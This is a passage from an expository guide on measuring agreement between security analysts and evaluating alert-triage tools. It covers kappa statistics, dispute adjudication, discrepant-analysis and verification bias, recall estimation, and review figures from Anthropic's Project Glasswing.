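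The exercise probably underestimates what the analysts understood. They had about five minutes per case, and 92% of them said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. Moosmann and colleagues also accept that some participants may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The reviewers initially agreed on only 82% of their codes. They disagreed about "developer test", the single valid explanation for Case 2. A reviewer working from written case notes found it too vague, while one with inside information about the SOC accepted it.

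Agreement can still be high when one easily found fact settles a case. All 12 analysts judged Case 1 correctly, and the asset database identified the source of the traffic as the company's own scanner. Moosmann and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues in which four analysts each judged nine of the same ten alerts correctly. But the 12 analysts agreed almost as well on Case 2, and hardly any of them could explain it. A team that measures agreement should therefore also read a sample of the analysts' reasons.

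### When the reference verdict is in doubt

Case 4 may have the wrong reference verdict. An internal load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic among servers, had repeatedly contacted a Microsoft address that Windows uses to check its internet connection. The researchers list this as a trivial false alarm, but in a footnote they write that although such traffic is legitimate, this machine should never have produced it, and they call the case "a true alarm".

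If the footnote is right, the three analysts marked wrong on this case were right, and the other nine were wrong. The number of correct verdicts would fall from 60 to 54, or from 83% to 75%. One of the three dissenters was among the three best performers and would have a perfect score, since this was their only verdict marked wrong. The other two were among the weakest performers, so a reviewer could easily have attributed their answers to carelessness.

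The footnote might be a mistake, since the rest of the paper treats the case as a false alarm. But both verdicts can be right if they answer different questions, because the traffic was harmless in itself but the machine should not have been sending it. A reference verdict should therefore come with the question it answers and the evidence for it. When several analysts reject the reference verdict, someone should recheck it before marking the analysts wrong.

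Case 6 has a similar problem. Its reference verdict was a true alarm, because security software had quarantined a malicious script. Moosmann and colleagues quote one analyst, as an example of detailed reasoning, who attributed the script to a penetration test, a simulated attack an organisation arranges to test its defences. If that analyst was right, the alert would be a benign trigger under the Illinois definitions. A team that combined data from the two SOCs without checking the definitions would train or score a tool on contradictory labels.

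### Different views of what a mistake costs

Two analysts can agree on what happened and how likely an attack is, but choose different verdicts because they worry about different mistakes. An engineer at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts there were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raised many "to be on the safe side". A missed attack could make the SOC look incompetent, while the customer bears much of the burden of an unnecessary alarm.

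The same pressures can make people cautious about acting. Another interviewee said that keeping services available was the top priority because outages led to fines. Someone in that position might be quick to report a suspicious machine but reluctant to disconnect it. In an in-house SOC, an analyst who is unsure can ask someone. One security chief described an analyst turning round to consult a manager three feet away.

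Managers and analysts also disagree about how a SOC should work. Kokulu and colleagues compared the answers of ten managers and eight analysts, although not everyone answered every question. Managers were more likely to complain of too little automation (78% against 33%), malfunctioning tools (67% against 38%) and slow responses (50% against 20%). Analysts were more likely to call the SOC's performance measures ineffective (50% against 10%). One analyst objected that counting events ignores how many were false positives and can make a SOC seem to be improving when it isn't.

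With so few interviewees, one different answer would shift these percentages by at least ten points. They were also not judging alerts, so the study doesn't show that managers and analysts would reach different verdicts, but it does suggest how that could happen. One manager's SOC had a target of 30 minutes for stopping the most urgent attacks. Where a manager judges analysts on speed, every extra check counts against the analyst, even if it would benefit the organisation.

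If analysts use different thresholds for escalating alerts, they should disagree in the same direction across many cases. If one analyst escalates twice as many alerts as a colleague with a similar workload, and both give similar estimates of how likely an attack is, they are probably using different thresholds. Disagreements caused by a lack of knowledge are more likely to cluster around particular machines or types of alert.

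### One person at different times

Analysts can also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the same raters to score four security problems. The raters had already scored two of them, and the researchers added the other two to make the repeats less obvious. For at least one of the repeats, 68% of the raters gave a different severity level than before, such as "medium" instead of "high".

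That figure counts people, and each person had two chances to change a rating. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters did not become generally stricter or more lenient. If every rating had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two, which matches the result. The inconsistency therefore seems to have been widespread rather than limited to a few erratic raters.

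The researchers deliberately repeated difficult items, so 43% is probably too high for ordinary work. Two of these items were flaws that had caused more disagreement in the main survey than similar flaws. The others were minor weaknesses that some raters did not consider vulnerabilities. Some raters may also have learned something in the meantime that justified a new rating. Verdicts on alerts could be more stable, particularly when one fact settles the matter.

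Still, a team should test whether analysts change their own ratings before it attributes a disagreement to differences between people. If a rater changes 43% of their own ratings, two raters with identical standards could disagree about as often. The team can put a few old cases back in the queue after several months. It needs to have saved the original evidence, because an address may have a new owner by then. Analysts should know that the team runs these tests, but not which cases are repeats.

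### One blocked connection, two verdicts

A hypothetical alert shows how to separate an error from a legitimate difference. An office laptop tries twice to reach a domain on a list of servers that attackers use to control infected machines, and the company's network blocks both attempts. Two analysts, Anna and Ben, read the same records, which show that the domain was listed a year ago, the laptop's security software has found nothing, and the laptop's owner clicked a link in a newsletter just before the attempts. Both analysts put the chance of an infection at about 2%, but Anna closes the alert as benign, while Ben closes it as suspicious and sends the laptop for examination.

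The examination takes four hours of staff time. Anna thinks that a missed infection would take 100 hours to clean up, because the laptop has access to very little. Ben thinks that it would take 1,000 hours, because an intruder could use the laptop to reach other machines. If an examination would catch any infection before it did harm, it is worth doing when

chance of infection × cost of a missed infection > cost of the examination.

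On Anna's figures, closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100, or 2 hours, which is less than the four-hour examination, so she would close it. On Ben's, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 hours, so he would examine it. Anna would want an examination only if the chance of infection were above 4%, and Ben only if it were above 0.4%.

Part of their disagreement is still about facts. Whether an intruder could reach other machines from the laptop depends on how the network is set up, which someone can check. Suppose that after checking, they both settle on 200 hours. The expected loss from closing the alert is now 4 hours, the same as the time the examination takes. Ben may still prefer the examination because he dislikes a small chance of a large loss, and Anna may prefer to spend the time on other alerts. They differ in risk tolerance, and neither is making a mistake.

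Anna and Ben could also have reached these verdicts through errors. Anna would be wrong to close the alert only because the network blocked the connection, since a block does nothing about the program that tried to connect. One of the weakest performers in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues gave this kind of reason: "action was prevented, it is OK". Ben would be wrong if he escalated because he had overlooked the record of the newsletter. If Anna used "benign" to mean only that no damage had occurred, she and Ben might actually agree about the event.

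The outcome of this one case can't show who was right. If the 2% estimate is sound, one in fifty such laptops will be infected, and closing the alert could still have been reasonable. If ten in fifty turned out to be infected, both analysts' estimates would be badly wrong.

Anna and Ben also shouldn't be the ones to decide how much risk to accept, because the organisation or its customer bears the loss. If the company requires an examination whenever a machine contacts a listed control server, Anna has broken the rule even though her reasoning is sound. She may have a good case for changing the rule, which she should take to whoever sets the policy. If the company has no rule, whether anyone examines the laptop depends on who is on shift.

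## Measuring agreement and settling disputed cases

To find out how often a verdict depends on who is on shift, a team needs two people to judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The team writes a label guide for them to use and calculates how well their answers agree. It then adjudicates (settles) the cases on which they differ, corrects the guide, and repeats the exercise with new cases.

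### Writing the label guide

A label guide lists the questions reviewers must answer about each case, the answers they can give and the evidence each answer needs. Each question should have its own field. For SOC alerts, a reasonable start is to adapt the three questions that separate attacks, failed attempts and benign triggers, and add a fourth about what action is needed.

| Field | Possible answers | Example of a rule the guide might need |
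|---|---|---|
| Did the reported event occur? | Yes, no, can't tell | Use records from the affected machine, not the alert's background links |
| Was it malicious? | Yes, no, can't tell | A penetration test that the organisation arranged is not malicious |
| Did it succeed? | Yes, no, can't tell, not applicable | Traffic that the firewall dropped did not succeed |
| What action is due? | None, monitor, investigate, contain | Name the policy that requires the action |

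If two analysts agree on the first three fields but differ on the last, the team probably needs a clearer policy, and investigating the alert further won't help.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give advice on checking automated scanners against human labels, and most of it applies here. They recommend defining every category, with examples of what does and doesn't belong, and sometimes adding an "other" category for unanticipated cases. All the definitions should be in the guide. If someone adds an extra definition to the tool's prompt, the tool and the reviewers will apply different standards.

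Measuring agreement can show that a field is unusable. For *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built a dataset of 600 invented employee requests to an AI agent. A language model labelled which of 15 permissions each request needed, such as reading a database or sending external email, and rated the sensitivity of the data as low, medium or high. Noyan labelled 60 requests independently and agreed with the model on about 97% of the permission decisions but only 60% of the sensitivity ratings. Agreement on permissions was higher partly because most were an easy "no", but the "medium" sensitivity rating was clearly a problem, and Noyan left sensitivity out of the results. A SOC that finds a field like this should redefine it or drop it.

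### Judging the cases blind

A short labelling trial exposes the worst problems with little effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to check an automated evaluator, a set of language-model judges that decided whether an attack had made an AI model give harmful help. Five people at FAR.AI, the testing organisation, first labelled the same 10 responses, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. They then divided 600 responses among themselves, and a second person labelled a fifth of them to measure agreement. This took much less work than labelling every response twice, but each of the 600 initial labels still depended on one person's judgement.

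Dubois and colleagues recommend that reviewers see neither the scanner's output nor any hint of what the researcher expects to find. In a SOC, that means hiding the tool's verdict, the ticket's status and colleagues' comments. Reviewers who check a draft tend to anchor on it, which is why Noyan labelled the requests before looking at the model's answers.

Even if the tool's verdict is hidden, it can still mislead reviewers when it has chosen their evidence. If it failed to query a log, both reviewers may miss the same fact and agree on the wrong answer. They should therefore work from the original systems on at least some cases. The sample should also include alerts that the tool did not flag, so that reviewers can find what it missed.

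### Cohen's kappa on 1,000 alerts

Suppose that analysts A and B judge the same 1,000 alerts and produce these counts.

| | B: malicious | B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: malicious | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: benign | 15 | 970 | 985 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 975 alerts, so their raw agreement is 97.5%. But two people who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time whatever they look at. If A had assigned 15 malicious labels at random and B had assigned 20, they would have agreed by chance on

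(0.015 × 0.020) + (0.985 × 0.980) = 0.9656,

or 96.56% of the alerts. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters improve on that figure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.975 − 0.9656) ÷ (1 − 0.9656), or about 0.27. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means only as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. A and B achieved about 27% of the possible improvement over chance.

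Agreement on the malicious class alone is easier to interpret. A and B gave 35 malicious labels in total, 10 of them on the 5 alerts that both labelled malicious, so agreement is 10 ÷ 35, or about 0.29. When one of them calls an alert malicious, the other usually doesn't. The same calculation for the benign class gives 0.99.

Raw agreement is 97.5% but kappa is only 0.27 because attacks are rare. If A and B had the same 25 disagreements on a balanced set, with 490 alerts that both called malicious and 485 that both called benign, raw agreement would still be 97.5% but kappa would be 0.95. Kappa compares the number of disagreements with the number expected by chance, which is about 500 on the balanced set but only about 34 on the original alerts.

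This kappa is imprecise even with 1,000 alerts, because only 30 of them were labelled malicious by at least one analyst. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.47.

### The dispute over kappa when attacks are rare

Critics object that kappa changes with the base rate even when the analysts' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two analysts each recognise 90% of attacks, wrongly flag 1% of harmless alerts, and make their mistakes independently. If half the alerts are attacks, their kappa will be about 0.80. It falls to 0.42 if 1% of alerts are attacks, and to 0.07 if 0.1% are. A manager who compared 0.07 with 0.80 might send the analysts for retraining even though they were equally accurate in both cases.

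Some statisticians therefore prefer coefficients that calculate chance agreement differently. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa sets it at 50% for two categories, whatever the base rate, and gives A and B a score of 0.95. Gwet's AC1 sets it low when one category dominates and gives 0.97.

Defenders of kappa reply that a low value is the right result, because agreeing that an ordinary alert is benign takes little skill and the team wants to know whether its analysts pick out the same attacks. A score of 0.97 would hide that A and B agreed on only 5 of the 30 alerts that at least one of them called malicious.

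For a SOC, kappa's defenders have the stronger argument about this queue, but its critics are right that kappa can't rank analysts who work on different queues. The team should publish the four counts, so that anyone can calculate any of these coefficients, and report agreement on the malicious class alongside kappa. It should compare pairs of analysts only on the same cases.

The base rate also makes a fixed pass mark unreliable. Many researchers use a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.27 counts as "fair" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". Timm and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80, but they had balanced two-thirds of their sample between successful and failed attacks. The same labellers would probably score lower on a sample where successes were rare. A SOC that adds suspicious alerts to its sample will raise kappa in the same way, and should disclose this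 when it reports the result.

### More reviewers or more categories

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who label every case. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more ratings per case. The raters can change from case to case, but each case needs the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing ratings, which makes it more practical for a SOC where people work different shifts. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and also works with ordered categories and numerical scores.

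Weighted kappa suits two raters and ordered categories, such as severity levels. It counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement ÷ weighted chance disagreement).

The 108 verdicts at the university SOC show how weighting changes kappa. Unweighted kappa between draft and filed verdicts is about 0.50. With "uncertain" placed between "malicious" and "benign", weighted kappa is 0.57 if a change from malicious to benign counts twice as much as a change from malicious to uncertain, and 0.63 if it counts four times as much. These figures do not measure independent agreement, because the analysts had seen the Companion's drafts.

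No formula can determine which weights are right, so the team should choose them before it sees the results. It should also ask whether "uncertain" belongs in the middle of the scale. An analyst may choose that label because the logs needed to judge the case are missing, rather than because the case seems halfway to malicious.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

Kappa can also measure agreement between programs, as long as they answer the same question. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 "skills" from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether a skill's instructions give an agent too much power or conceal what it does.

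At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. For 81.9% of these, only one scanner did, and all three flagged 468. Kappa for each pair of scanners was between 0.045 and 0.082.

SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the skills, and VirusTotal flagged under 8%. With rates that far apart, kappa between them could not have exceeded about 0.16, even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did. VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa of 0.054 is better evidence that they flag different ones.

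That is largely what one would expect from tools that inspect different things. The registry combines the scanners' results with other information in an automated final verdict. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Among the much larger group with a "suspicious" verdict, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry shouldn't let any single scanner decide. Their figures are also strong evidence against using a majority vote. The counts for the malicious group imply that two or more scanners flagged at most 34 of the 206 skills, so a majority vote would have cleared at least 172. A language model produced these verdicts, and nobody has released human labels to check them against, but a team should still expect to lose real detections if it requires two specialised tools to agree.

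### Four ways to settle a dispute

The choice of method matters most when human reviewers are almost evenly split, such as when three of five analysts call an alert benign and two call it malicious.

A majority vote labels the alert benign. Voting is quick and requires no meeting, but the label doesn't show that the case was close, and the majority can outvote the only person who knows the deciding fact. In the disputed connectivity-check case at the SOC in German-speaking Europe, the vote would have been nine to three for "false alarm", and the three dissenters may have been right.

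Having a senior analyst settle disputed cases produces a clear answer, usually one that fits the organisation's policy. But that person's mistakes and blind spots then become the standard for everyone else. Analysts who know who will decide may also start to predict that person's answer instead of giving their own.

Discussion can bring out facts that a vote would miss, because an analyst who recognises a machine can tell the others. It takes more time, and the group may simply defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method, which Dubois and colleagues list as an alternative to majority vote, reduces the pressure to defer. People answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again. In either case, the team should save the original labels first and calculate agreement from those, because labels that people changed after discussion can't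 measure independent agreement.

The team can also keep the spread of opinions as the label, here "three benign, two malicious". If a tool calls this alert malicious, the team can record that the tool agreed with two of five analysts instead of marking it wrong. Koc and colleagues propose something similar for a future version of their dataset, in which reviewers would label separate features of each skill, such as its declared purpose, its privileges and any hidden instructions. The researchers would publish the reviewers' disagreement as a finding in its own right.

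A label recording that two of five analysts called an alert an attack doesn't settle how to handle the alert. It also doesn't mean the alert has a 40% chance of being an attack, since all five analysts may be missing the same log. If the analysts split because a question in the guide was ambiguous, keeping the split in the label only preserves a drafting mistake.

A sensible compromise is to let analysts share facts and vote again privately, after which the policy owner settles the ticket by making the final decision on the action. The set of cases used to score the tool can keep the original and later votes, along with the reasons for any change.

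### Two relabelling exercises from 2026

When a tool and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. Timm and colleagues compared their evaluator with the 600 human labels and found 84 disagreements. In 74 of them, the human had recorded a successful attack and the evaluator had not. In the other 10, the reverse was true.

Reviewers then labelled all 84 again. They saw only the request and the model's response, not the earlier label or the evaluator's verdict. They reversed 18 of the human labels, 16 from success to failure and 2 the other way. Because every reversal removed a disagreement, agreement between evaluator and humans rose from 86% to 89%. The share of successful attacks that the evaluator missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and the share of failures that it wrongly counted as successes fell from 2.9% to 2.3%.

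The correction mattered most where successes were rare. The first labels for 100 responses from one model, GPT-5.5, included five successes, all of which the evaluator had missed. After the second pass, no responses were labelled as successes. A few labelling mistakes can account for every case in a rare class, so a SOC that scores a tool on a handful of attacks should have someone check each one.

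The causes of disagreement were split differently in Noyan's permission dataset. The paper reports disagreements on 20 of the 60 requests, attributing 10 to human error and 8 to the model, with 2 ambiguous. (Judging by its other figures, the 20 may be individual permission decisions on 19 requests.) After the corrections, kappa between the model and the human labels rose from 0.917 to 0.967.

Noyan, the only reviewer, assigned the first labels blind but settled each dispute after reading the model's justification. A good explanation can reveal a real oversight, but it can also persuade a reviewer to abandon a correct answer. Settling the disputes lowered the score for permissions the model granted unnecessarily, weighted by how dangerous they were, from 15 to 2, although the model had not changed. Noyan acknowledges that reviewing one's own labels risks bias and released the log of decisions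 so that others can check them.

Reviewers changed 21% of the disputed human labels in the blind exercise, compared with half in Noyan's exercise. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to blinding. A team that wants to use relabelled cases as reference verdicts should still follow the blind procedure and have someone other than the original labeller relabel them.

### Errors that the tool and the reviewer share

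Both exercises corrected labels only where the model and the person had disagreed. Rechecking those cases can raise the tool's measured agreement or leave it unchanged, but only rechecking the cases where they agreed could lower it.

In the leaderboard study, the evaluator matched the first human label on 516 responses. Some of these received a second human label, but the researchers used it only to measure agreement between labellers, not to correct the first. If a blind second pass had reversed 18 of the 516 labels, or 3.5%, the whole gain in agreement would have disappeared. Some reversals seem likely, because a kappa of 0.80 on a sample like this one implies that two labellers differed on roughly one response in ten.

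Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as comparing a new test with an imperfect one, assuming the result is correct wherever they agree, and sending only the disagreements to a third test. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, find that the resulting bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, warns that the method can inflate results markedly. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also gives the problem special attention.

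The bias arises even when the arbiter never makes a mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. Among 1,000 alerts, 20 are real attacks. The tool and an analyst both flag 10 of them, the analyst alone flags 4, the tool alone flags 2, and both miss the remaining 4 because neither has the relevant log. The analyst alone also flags 4 harmless alerts, and the tool alone flags 6 other harmless ones.

| What serves as the reference | Attacks in the reference | Of these, flagged by the tool | Measured recall |
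|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's verdicts | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| The same verdicts, with disputes corrected | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| The truth | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The arbiter correctly settles all 16 disputes, but the recall estimate ends up further from the true value than before. The 4 attacks that both the tool and the analyst missed never reach the arbiter, so they remain in the reference as benign alerts and don't lower the tool's estimated recall. The effect will be strongest where the tool and the analyst make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same logs.

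One honest way to handle disputed cases is to report the results of a second check without using them to change any labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a new test for respiratory infections, used a third test on 86 results that conflicted with those of an established test. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers published those numbers but did not reclassify any results, because they had not retested any samples on which the first two tests agreed.

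It is more informative to send the arbiter a random sample of agreed cases along with the disputed ones. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* attributes this idea to Meier and proposes a way to estimate a test's accuracy from the results. In a SOC, mixing the two groups also means the arbiter can't assume every case is contentious. But the sample needs to be large. In the hypothetical comparison, the tool and the analyst both called 974 alerts benign and were wrong about 4 of them. A random sample of 100 of those alerts would miss all 4 about two times in three.

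## Estimating the tool's error rate from reviewed cases

A team can draw conclusions about a tool from reviewed cases only if it knows how those cases were selected. In many SOCs, analysts open only the alerts that the tool flags. The team can then estimate the tool's precision but not its recall, because any attacks the tool missed are among the alerts that nobody opened. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

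On one day, the hypothetical team receives 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from attacks. Reviewers check all 109 flagged alerts and a random 100 of the 9,891 unflagged ones. They will almost certainly get these results.

| | Attack | Not an attack | Reviewed | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9,891 |

Calculated from the reviewed cases alone, recall is 9 out of 9, or 100%, and the false-positive rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The true figures are 90% and 1%. The team can correct the false-positive rate by weighting. Each reviewed unflagged alert stands for about 99 unflagged alerts, so the 100 harmless ones represent all 9,891, and the rate returns to 1%. Weighting can't correct recall, because the sample contains no missed attacks to weight. If it had included the day's one missed attack, weighting would have counted that attack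 as about 99, and recall would have been 8%.

The precision figure is right only because the reviewers checked every flag. If they had checked only the flags that looked most serious, the figure would probably have been too high. A program that reviews only a sample should draw it at random from a stated period, and reviewers shouldn't swap a difficult case for an easier one.

### What a clean sample allows

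If the team reviews 300 random unflagged alerts and finds no attack, it can say with 95% confidence that attacks make up no more than about 1% of all unflagged alerts. If the share of attacks were *p*, the chance of finding none in 300 reviews would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* reviews that find no attack.

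The miss rate is the share of unflagged alerts that are attacks, so a rate of 1% can mean that the tool misses most attacks. One per cent of 9,891 unflagged alerts is 99 missed attacks a day, while the tool catches 9.

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the share that are attacks | Missed attacks a day, at most | Lowest recall this allows | Work at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99 | 8% | 50 hours |
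| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 48% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 5,000 hours |

To show that the tool catches at least 90% of attacks, the team would need to review 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged alerts and find no attacks among them. The review would take 625 eight-hour shifts, and it would probably find some attacks, because one in 9,891 unflagged alerts is an attack. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three on average, and the chance of it containing none is only about 5%.

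The rule also assumes that draws are independent, but attacks produce alerts in bursts. At the Illinois SOC, successful attacks triggered alerts on only three of 578 days. A sample of 30,000 alerts from a week without any of those days would have shown no missed attacks, no matter how often the tool misses them. The sample should therefore cover many days.

Cases that reviewers can't settle don't count as clean. If reviewers mark 6 of the 300 cases "can't tell", up to 2% of the sample could be attacks, and the rule of three no longer applies.

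### Other ways to find missed attacks

Stratified sampling puts more of the reviewers' time where misses are likely. Over 30 days the team has about 297,000 unflagged alerts, of which perhaps 30,000 scored just below the tool's threshold. Reviewers check 2,000 of those and find two attacks, which implies about 30 in the whole group. They also check 1,000 of the other 267,000 and find none. The tool caught 270 attacks, so the best estimate of its recall is 90%. But by the rule of three, the larger group could still contain 800 more missed attacks, which would lower recall to about 25%. The estimate of 30 is also imprecise because it is based on only two attacks, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 110. Stratifying by the tool's own score works worst for attacks the tool can't recognise at all, because those may score near zero. Some of the strata should therefore be based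 on something else, such as how important the machine is.

A team can measure recall directly by planting attacks, because it knows how many there are. If the tool flags 54 of 60, its recall on attacks of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. Sixty such tests are more informative about recall than thousands of random reviews. The result may not hold for real intruders, who may do something the testers haven't thought of. Testers often take their attacks from the same public descriptions that rule writers use. Label guides normally class an arranged penetration test as not malicious, so the team needs to make an exception for planted attacks when it scores the tool.

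Incident records show how the tool handled attacks that somebody discovered. The Illinois researchers had 11 such attacks, and the network alerts revealed 7, or 64%. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 35% to 85%. The records arrive late and omit attacks nobody has noticed. They can also overstate the tool's detection rate, because an attack it flagged is more likely to be recorded than one it missed.

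A second detector gives a further estimate, if it works independently of the first. Suppose it finds 150 attacks in a month and the tool had flagged 135 of them. The tool's recall on those is 90%, and if they are typical, its 270 detections imply 300 attacks in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. The calculation is

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both.

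Two detectors that read the same logs tend to miss the same attacks, which makes the estimated total too low. In the earlier example of discrepant analysis, the tool found 12 attacks and the analyst found 14, with 10 in common. The formula gives about 17 attacks, but there were 20. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of attack overlap little, which makes the estimate too high. Someone also has to confirm the second detector's flags before counting them.

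For most SOCs, planted attacks are the best main measure of recall, because a random sample large enough to measure it would be too large to review. A few hundred random reviews a month are still worthwhile, since random review is the only one of these methods that could find an attack nobody had thought to look for.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

All of this treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth. Two figures describe how far it falls short. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the reviewer recognises, and specificity is the share of harmless alerts that the reviewer correctly clears. If the team knows both, it can correct an observed share with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

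true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. They check 1,000 flagged alerts, of which 83 are attacks. They recognise 66 of those and also call 46 harmless alerts attacks, so they report 112 attacks and a precision of 11.2%. The formula gives

(0.112 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.062 ÷ 0.75, or about 8.3%,

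which is the true precision. An uncorrected report would have made the tool look about a third more precise than it is.

The correction depends on accurate figures for the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity. If the team had assumed a specificity of 90%, it would have calculated a precision of 1.7% from the same reviews. To measure both figures, the team can give reviewers planted attacks and other cases with well-established answers. A sensitivity of 80% is not pessimistic, since analysts in the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues identified the two true alarms in 19 of 24 answers (about 79%).

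The formula is unreliable for unflagged alerts because attacks among them are very rare. At a specificity of 95%, reviewers who checked 30,000 of these alerts would report about 1,500 false attacks and two or three real ones. A second, more thorough investigation of every reported attack can remove most of the false ones, but it can't recover the attacks that reviewers missed, so the team should raise its limit to allow for them. With a sensitivity of 80%, 300 clean reviews support a limit of 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%.

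Even that may be too optimistic, because a reviewer who recognises 80% of attacks overall may recognise far fewer of those the tool missed, particularly if the tool missed them because a log was absent.

### Hiding the tool's verdict from part of the sample

Reviewers tend to agree with a verdict they can see, which makes the tool look more accurate. They will probably miss more attacks among alerts marked "benign", so the tool seems to have missed fewer. They will probably also confirm more harmless alerts marked "malicious", which raises the tool's measured precision. The correction formula can't remove these errors if it uses one sensitivity and one specificity for all the reviews, because the reviewers now have different error rates on flagged and unflagged alerts.

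If reviewers recognise 80% of attacks when the tool's verdict is hidden but only 40% when the ticket is marked "benign", they will find half as many of the tool's misses in a sample that shows the verdict. Hiding the verdict could therefore matter more than doubling the sample.

Even with the verdict deleted from the ticket, a reviewer can tell what the tool decided if the batch is called "unflagged sample". The team should mix flagged and unflagged alerts in one queue, in random order.

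The team doesn't need reviewers to judge every case blind, without seeing the tool's draft. A blind review requires a full investigation, which takes more work than checking a draft, and the team also wants to know how well analysts and the tool perform together. It can randomly select some cases for blind review to estimate the tool's error rate, and use the rest to measure how well the usual procedure performs.

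### Anthropic's vulnerability programme

The largest public example of these problems is Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic started in April 2026. In this project, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models search widely used software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms reproduce a selection of the candidates, decide whether each is real, and rate its severity. Confirmed candidates go to the software's maintainers.

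Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the review counts for 22 May, and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gives the report and patch counts for that date. The later figures come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
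| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Of these, valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed mostly findings rated severe, rather than a random selection. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a second run of the model first filtered out minor or doubtful findings, and the most severe of the rest went to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by 22 May, people had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical. That leaves only about 150 of the 1,900 reviews for the other 16,817 candidates, nearly three-quarters of the total. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the May figures, similarly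 objected that the 90.8% figure might describe only the best candidates.

"Valid" is also a broad category. It includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security vendor VulnCheck doubts the 94.2%, citing more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawals on the programme's public ledger. These don't refute the percentage, because a ledger duplicate is a second report of a flaw that Claude had already found, which can be real, and Anthropic sometimes withdraws an entry only because it has edited the details. But VulnCheck is right that a percentage of valid findings doesn't show how many separate, useful discoveries there were.

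### How often people changed the severity

The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

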